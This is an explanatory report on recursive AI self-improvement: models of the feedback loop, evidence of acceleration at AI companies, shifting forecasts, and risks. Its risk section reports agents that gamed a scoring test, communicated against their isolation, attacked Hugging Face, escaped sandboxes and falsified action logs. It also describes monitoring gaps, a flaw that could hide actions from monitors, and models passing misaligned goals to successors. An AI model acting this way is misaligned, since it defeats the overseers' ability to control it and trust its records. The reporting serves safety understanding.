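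If training becomes twice as efficient, though, a company can either produce an equally good model in half the time or use the full three months to produce a better one. Shorter training cycles therefore bring smaller improvements per cycle. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

Ord worked out what such delays do to the feedback loop. The key quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the loop once. Call the length of the *n*th round $T_n$ and the improvement it brings $\Delta A_n$. Ord proves that ability *A* grows to infinity by some finite date if and only if

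$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The left-hand condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the right-hand one means that the improvements add up without limit. Both conditions must hold, so even enormous improvements don't help if the rounds don't get shorter quickly enough.

If the rounds start at 12 months and keep halving, they all fit into 24 months, and ability becomes infinite by then even if each round adds the same small amount. If the rounds instead last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months, they also shrink toward zero, but the first 100 take more than five years and the total time has no limit. Ability then can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds. The same is true if no round can be shorter than, say, a week.

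Growth can still be extremely fast. If each round takes three months and adds the square of the current ability, an ability of 2 rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and exceeds three million at the end of the first year. So Ord's theorem removes the infinity from the equations but doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

Ord thinks a milder course is quite plausible, in which each round improves AI by a fixed percentage and the rounds get shorter until they reach some minimum length. If each round brought a 20% improvement and the rounds shrank from six months to two weeks, AI that had been improving by 44% a year would improve about 115-fold a year. Growth would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a steady rate for a time, and level off as AI approached some upper limit.

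How fast this would be depends on the minimum generation time, which differs greatly between kinds of improvement. An agent may be able to rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times.

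### Dividing the work

A larger workforce can't easily speed up experiments that depend on earlier results. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments that each take a week, and researchers need every result to choose the next experiment. The project takes ten weeks whether it has ten researchers or ten million. They could save time by running all the possible follow-up experiments at once, but with ten options at each step, ten steps produce ten billion combinations.

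Trammell uses an extreme case of this idea to show why chips alone can't remove the problem. Even if each number inside a ten-trillion-number model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, too many to store, let alone test. More computing power lets a company run more lines of experiments at once, but shortening any one line takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

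This is one source of the ceiling that Trammell places on useful research effort. The other is coordination. A million artificial researchers would have to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. If at most 50,000 agents could usefully work on AI research at once, it would make no difference whether a company's chips could run two million or 200 million.

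It is hard to tell from history where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, past data would show more researchers producing more progress right up to the ceiling, and estimates of *r* from those data would miss it. Anthropic is already trying to raise the ceiling with its agent teams, but finding better ways to coordinate agents is itself research, subject to the same constraints.

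### What researchers have measured

Compute is the only one of these limits whose effect on AI research anyone has tried to estimate directly from company data. Whitfill and Wu plan to follow their estimates with randomised trials, which could show how well researchers cope with fewer chips. Researchers have projected the supply of internet text, but they don't know in how many fields automatic checking can replace it. METR's measurements give some idea of how fast AI is taking over longer tasks, but Tadepalli needed a model to derive a limit on research from them.

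The limits on time and parallel work are still almost entirely theoretical. People know roughly how long a training run takes today, but not how short a useful round of improvement could become. Nobody has established how many agents can usefully share a research problem, although outsiders could run small versions of the experiment that Trammell proposes. Only the companies know certain other figures, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which is partly why Chan and colleagues want reporting rules. Even complete figures would leave some doubt. Ord shows that the returns over any limited period can't settle whether growth will continue to accelerate.

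## Is AI progress already speeding up?

AI progress has probably sped up at Anthropic, and AI's own work is probably a large part of the reason. In November METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind that estimate, and Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. Even a doubling would fall well short of an intelligence explosion. A year's progress would take six months, but the pace might not increase any further.

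### What would count as a speed-up

AI progress can speed up even if AI does none of the research. Companies might add chips at a higher rate, hire more people, or discover a kind of training that works unusually well for a year or two. Their revenue, which pays for more chips, has been growing faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

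Anthropic's safety policy includes a test meant to separate AI's contribution to progress from other causes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the test as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

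A company could pass this test without being close to an explosion. Suppose AI systems become 10% better, their improved research makes them another 2% better, that adds a further 0.4%, and so on. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so this loop has a strength of 0.2, and the gains add up to 12.5%. At a strength of 0.5, the total would be 20%. At 1, each gain would produce another just as large, and progress would continue with no new chips or staff. Above 1, progress would accelerate. After full automation, the strength of the loop is *r*. Until then it is presumably lower, because better AI speeds up only the part of the research that AI does.

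Chan and colleagues wrote in September that productivity gains had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. They took this assessment from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published in July. The most detailed evidence on the question came out five weeks after the warning.

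### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people there and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

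The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version, called AECI, includes models the company has not released. METR found that the AECI score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the result depends on choices that the interval doesn't cover. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

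When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If some of the older scores are too low, the line through them could have the wrong slope, and part of the doubling would be a measurement error.

It also matters whether the speed-up will last. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may simply have been a larger model, in which case the speed-up could be temporary, with progress slowing again once compute returned to its trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit this explanation, because their scores show a single jump at Mythos and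 no change in the rate of progress. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit it, because they continue to rise at the faster rate.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This would allow a middle position, that AI may have sped up the research since Mythos but by less than METR's headline figure.

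| Way of measuring Anthropic's progress | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos plus a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

None of these figures is below 1, so it is fairly safe to say that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster. The cause is harder to establish. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without help from AI.

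METR also thinks other factors helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. This is consistent with the 80%, because the factors that started the acceleration need not be the ones sustaining the faster pace now. Smith quotes METR as saying it could "confidently determine" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That would rule out the simplest version of the larger-model explanation, but outsiders can't check METR's finding.

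They can't check much else either, because Anthropic redacted evidence that includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the warning, but Anthropic withheld the analysis behind it. METR says its staff and Anthropic's researchers are very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

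Anthropic had reasons to report a high figure for the acceleration and reasons to report a low one. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. But a doubling would also trigger the company's own safety threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

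METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further and reads the results as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

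### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

Google's figure for code changes that still needed a human, about 88%, is a poor measure of how much human time the changes took, which is what matters for speed. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, Google counted a change as fully autonomous if people had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. AI did 91.3% of the work on code changes by September, but only 11.9% of requests to add code met this standard. The remaining 88.1% would include both a change that took three short typed corrections and one whose central part a researcher rewrote by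 hand.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI systems helped design the models, tune their settings, generate their training data and find their faults. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control some of the compute used to develop the next models.

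The two accounts overlap less than the headlines suggest. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that assists researchers and did not claim that the loop ran on its own. AI could do much useful work at Google without progress speeding up if ideas were also getting harder to find. Releasing four models in five weeks shows how fast a company can finish products, but the models may differ mostly in size and price.

But the accounts conflict over Argon, the first of those four models. In October Google attributed the model's strength to compute and organisation, while in November its chief, Kavukcuoglu, credited AI's help with the whole series. The October account deserves more weight because Google compared an index with its earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in a newspaper interview. However, the October account covers only the months up to September, so it can't rule out a change since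 then.

### The public record

Outsiders have two main measures of their own. On Epoch AI's public version of the capabilities index, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The old AECI rate was similar, at about 15 points a year, which is dprkay's reading of the current trend (29 points a year) divided by 1.9.

The public index had kept rising at roughly its old pace while Anthropic's internal scores rose twice as fast. This may be because companies keep their best models to themselves for a time, or because competitors progressed more slowly than Anthropic. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the public index, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. At the old pace, a five-point gain would take about four months. Two models from different companies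 are better evidence of a speedup than one, but a few more releases at this rate would be much more convincing.

By contrast, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis from early 2026, found that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months works out to the same rate. By this measure, AI progress roughly doubled in speed, but the change came in 2024, when AI was doing very little of the research.

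The early-2026 analysis linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Companies had started from a low base, so they could increase their spending on it very quickly. The pace was therefore likely to drop in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of their compute. As of November it hadn't dropped. AI labour might be making up for a fading boost from reinforcement learning, or the boost might not have faded yet. The measure is also less reliable than it was, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge, so it could miss a recent acceleration.

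### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers there by much more than a factor of two.

Capability grows through training compute and through software. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let *c* be the contribution of compute to yearly growth and *s* that of software. For overall progress to go *m* times as fast, software progress must speed up by a factor of

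$$m + (m-1)\frac{c}{s}$$

With *m* = 2, this is 3 if compute and software contributed equally and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

The next step allows for experiments, which AI labour can't completely replace. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that each can partly stand in for the other, as in Whitfill and Wu's model when σ = 1. Labour then has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so after several months it takes still more labour to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that labour has to increase about 10 times in total, with a wide margin either way.

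Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, measures how much AI speeds up a company's staff as "serial labour acceleration". A tenfold acceleration is different from having ten times as many researchers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI helping the company as much as if all its technical staff worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. In April the post said that a fourfold acceleration was very unlikely, and that it would call for a radically different forecast if it turned out to be true.

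Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the calculated figure. People aren't good at judging such things, so the agreement counts for less. The table applies the first two steps to the rest of METR's range, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in software | Speed-up in research labour |
|---|---|---|
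| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

The upper rows of this table fit what people report elsewhere, but the lower rows would be astonishing. In a survey published in May, METR found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work and 3 times in its speed. It gave reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high. Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code to calculate that coding agents gave the company's researchers an uplift of more than 2 times, but assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the result.

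An experiment would be better than a survey, but METR's has had problems too. METR used to choose at random whether developers could use AI on each task. By February, METR explained, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results had become unreliable and probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

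If Cotra's figures are roughly right, they also bear on the compute bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is 0.5 and compute and labour have equal weight, extra labour can at most double research effort, so AI labour could not have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. A true doubling of overall progress would therefore be evidence against a bottleneck that tight. An overall speed-up of 1.4 would not be, because it requires software progress to be less than twice as fast.

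### Ramez Naam's objection

The day before the warning came out, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which argues against an imminent explosion. Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies. But Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that takes a strength of 1, today's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a total gain of only 11 to 12.5%.

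Naam's account of a weak loop is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' view that gains from newer systems are nearing the threshold. It is more compatible with an *r* above 1, because *r* applies after full automation, while Naam describes the current loop. The loop should be expected to be weak while people still choose the problems and intervene partway through the work. The disagreement is about how fast it will strengthen.

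Smith summarizes Naam's case as four arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each increase in its ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, continued progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign of acceleration yet.

The November evidence most weakens Naam's last point. METR's assessment is a sign that progress has accelerated, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt an explosion, found that it had. But their analysis supports Naam's other points. According to Smith, it found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

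METR's figures don't refute the estimate of the loop's strength either. METR fitted a single steeper line to the scores since October 2025, whereas in an explosion the line would bend upwards. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models, which could be an early bend or just the result of more data.

Naam (2026) replied to METR and several forecasters in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using new data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it. Extending METR's time horizons with the capabilities index suggests that the best models of 1 September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.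 When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

This is the best evidence against treating benchmark horizons as a guide to real research. But an 80% success rate is a harsh standard for everyday requests, because some are vague and others are impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them as written, AI would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. AI can therefore have a short horizon at that standard and still do well on much longer, well-specified tasks.

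A short horizon is also compatible with a large speed-up. A researcher who hands over forty tasks a day and checks the results may get far more done, even if each task would have taken fifteen minutes or less. But a short horizon is evidence against the idea that people will soon be able to leave the process altogether.

Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has published too little of the kind needed. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. So the strongest evidence for a speed-up and the strongest evidence against long autonomous projects come from different companies. Anthropic may be well ahead of the others, or it may only look that way because of how it measures progress. Naam says it is irresponsible for a company to withhold the evidence when it expects AI to double its pace of progress, and wants Anthropic to publish what OpenAI has published.

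### How the forecasts moved

METR's estimate concerns the present pace, but forecasts depend much more on whether the pace keeps rising. A milestone ten years away at the old rate would take five years if progress stayed twice as fast. If progress were twice as fast in the first year, four times as fast in the second and eight times as fast in the third, the milestone would take two and a half years. If the pace doubled every six months instead, it would take about 20 months. The same year of progress at Anthropic could be the start of any of these three scenarios.

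The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, chose something close to the fast end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

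Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, was even more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Christiano does not say that a takeover will happen, but this is an unusually short timeframe for a researcher to name.

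The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for partly different reasons. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

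Patel cites METR's assessment but argues mainly from mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without those abilities. Patel also thinks they matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain why it works.

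Critics replied that somebody first has to decide what "better" means. One of them, Cindy Wu, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat on. Patel points to scores that already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and suggests others, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also paid for a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress in the initial stage of training than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers routinely filter and generate data, so AI could plausibly take over this work without experts from every other field.

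The reply answers much of Wu's objection, but the comparison with mathematics has another weakness. A computer can check a proof of even a deep theorem with little computation, while testing whether a training method works at the largest scale may take a large share of a company's chips for weeks. Even if AI became as good at AI research as it is at proofs, it could still spend most of its time waiting for results.

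These changes of mind are also less independent than they may appear. Cotra, Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project were all reacting at least in part to the same redacted assessment, and several of them had discussed it with each other. Cotra thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for comments, and Patel thanks their co-author Thomas Larsen for help with the essay. If Anthropic's index turned out to be too high, most of the new forecasts would have to move back toward the old ones.

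Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks views have shifted in the right direction but that some people have gone too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and criticises those who changed their minds for being surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months. But people close to the subject had good reason to be surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

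Neither Naam nor Theo Jaffee was persuaded. Jaffee pointed out that, in OpenAI's data, AI fails to fully automate even small research tasks. Smith remains agnostic about an explosion and doubts that whether one happens matters much in practice. AI already surpasses people in many respects, and Smith expects it to surpass them in most or all respects fairly soon, with or without an explosion.

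## What would an intelligence explosion put at risk?

An intelligence explosion would threaten people's control over AI, the time societies need to prepare for new technology, and the balance of power between and within states. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. OpenAI's agents got out of control on a small scale in July 2026, and people at AI companies review only a tiny share of what such agents do. The case for a danger to the balance of power still rests almost entirely on argument. Some of the worst outcomes could also happen without an explosion, so Smith doubts that people are having the right debate.

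### Cures years early

Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring benefits such as medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing years or decades sooner than AI would otherwise help deliver them. If a disease kills half a million people a year, a cure that arrives ten years sooner saves about five million lives. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to take into account the lives that such a delay would lose.

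However, AI that designs a drug in an afternoon can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Chan and colleagues mention such delays as a reason to doubt that superhuman AI would transform technology quickly. The delays would hold back cures, but not harm that needs only software. An intelligence explosion could therefore bring some of its dangers well before most of its benefits.

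### Viruses and vaccines

Even if AI improved slowly, it could help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks, and it could put many people out of work. An intelligence explosion would give society less time to avoid these harms, for example by agreeing not to develop a particular ability, and less time to adapt to any that still occurred.

This matters most where defences can't speed up as much as threats. In computer security they might keep pace, because AI can help defenders find and fix flaws as fast as it helps attackers exploit them. But Chan and colleagues note that the defenders' organisations can still be slow. For example, this autumn OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the root cause had been gone from Brotli's source code since February, before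 anyone knew it was a security risk. But Brotli's developers didn't release a new version at the time, so ordinary users remained exposed for months.

Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose it takes a year to design either a virus or a vaccine, and another six months to make the vaccine and give it out. Responding to a new virus then takes 18 months. If AI cuts both design times to a week, the response takes just over six months, but an attacker could design about 25 more viruses before the first vaccination campaign was over. Defenders would respond faster to each virus but could still be overwhelmed by the number of them. The example exaggerates the attacker's speed, because making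 and testing a virus also takes laboratory work.

The order in which abilities arrive could add to the problem. Chan and colleagues give the example of models skilled in biology arriving before good safeguards against their misuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second danger Chan and colleagues describe is that people lose control of the AI systems themselves. Their main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

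In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, through a message board they improvised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

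The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The attack couldn't have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't include the check they were trying to get round.

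Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined in anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. To get information for the others, some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked. In the reasoning they read, the purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer and never people, but people use the same records to find out what happened.

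The investigation's three members spent a total of six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week in July, and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although the members say they disclosed any important removals.

OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. If progress were ten times as fast as today, as in Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI would advance as much in those eight weeks as it now does in about a year and a half.

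OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and thought it might be the last one people get. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) called the step from incidents like this to human extinction "very religious". Lambert thinks that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when they were supposed to.

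Lambert's point is a good reason to give less weight to the mood inside the companies, but it doesn't change what the agents did. Extinction would indeed take several more steps. In Chan and colleagues' account, more capable systems would first have to keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that people struggled to shut down. In July, much of the activity faded because the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI stopped the rest. But agents that cheated on a test and could pool their work were able to take the early steps without being superhuman or planning to take power.

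### Two pauses in training

OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the July attack (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). It announced a second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one incident, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. The agents do not seem to have revealed non-public information in any of the incidents.

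Reuters later gave a more worrying reason for the second pause. In September, a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, two months after the attack from which OpenAI was supposed to have learned to prevent this. The company resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, and Chan and colleagues' warning came out during those six days.

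While OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, it kept using agents. It had teams of them try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

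### Fifty transcripts a week

As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a fault and may lose the expertise to recognise one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the handover to AI into three parts, first the work, then its review, and finally the decisions. The handover of the work has gone furthest. In November OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from the 3.1 it reported in September.

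AI is quickly taking over review too. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. That could still be adequate if the monitors are good, because the 50 come from the most suspicious cases and are much more informative than a random sample would be. But if the monitors can't detect some kind of fault, no person will see it in the transcripts they review.

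Companies have a strong incentive to reduce the human role further. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 80% of the time in Anthropic's Claude sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. If nobody had to respond, the same work would take about a fifth of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues fear what they call a misalignment cycle, in which an AI system with undesirable goals helps to train its successor and passes those goals on, perhaps by tampering with the training data. If the system also helps to test the successor, it can conceal the problem. Testing is already difficult because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to misbehave.

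This chain is plausible, but nobody has observed bad goals growing stronger over several generations. The outcome depends on whether people and their tools remove faults faster than each round of training adds or preserves them. An explosion would make removing faults harder by shortening the rounds. If a thorough check of a new model takes two months, a company can check every model when they arrive six months apart, but when they arrive every three weeks it has to skip about two in three or delay the rest of its research.

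The Apollo report overstates how much decision-making people have already given up. Its summary infers from Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI-led work that companies are increasingly handing decisions such as safety assessments over to AI. But the figure doesn't measure who makes those decisions, and the report later acknowledges that people still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps.

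Narayanan expects humans to remain a bottleneck in AI research, and he considers that bottleneck essential to staying in control. He says people don't have to supervise every task as long as they can intervene at enough points in the process. He thinks they could lose that ability if self-improvement became a fully closed loop. Although he doubts that an explosion is close, he largely agrees with Chan and colleagues about what would make one dangerous.

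Citing OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. They add that using AI reliably as an overseer is still an unsolved problem. OpenAI relies partly on AI monitors that read the reasoning that models write out as they work. After the July attack, it committed much more computing power to this monitoring and used hindsight to improve how well the monitors catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. Monitors improved in this way could still miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

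Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on the July agents' written reasoning to work out why they acted as they did. The agents had studied how to falsify their actions but showed no sign of looking for ways to falsify their reasoning. Investigators would have much less evidence if models that reason silently carried out a similar attack.

### A four-month lead

The third danger is that an explosion makes some person, company or state too powerful for anyone else to restrain. According to Chan and colleagues, courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments can act as checks only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the others.

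An intelligence explosion could turn one state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. A rival that believed an explosion was near might threaten or attack first, so this danger could arise even if the explosion never came.

Within a state or company, people with privileged or secret access to the best systems might use them to win over key decision-makers. In the longer run, automation could also make it easier to seize power illegally. A leader who attempts this needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems took over those jobs, fewer people could refuse. An AI system that always obeyed its operator would avoid the second danger but make this one worse.

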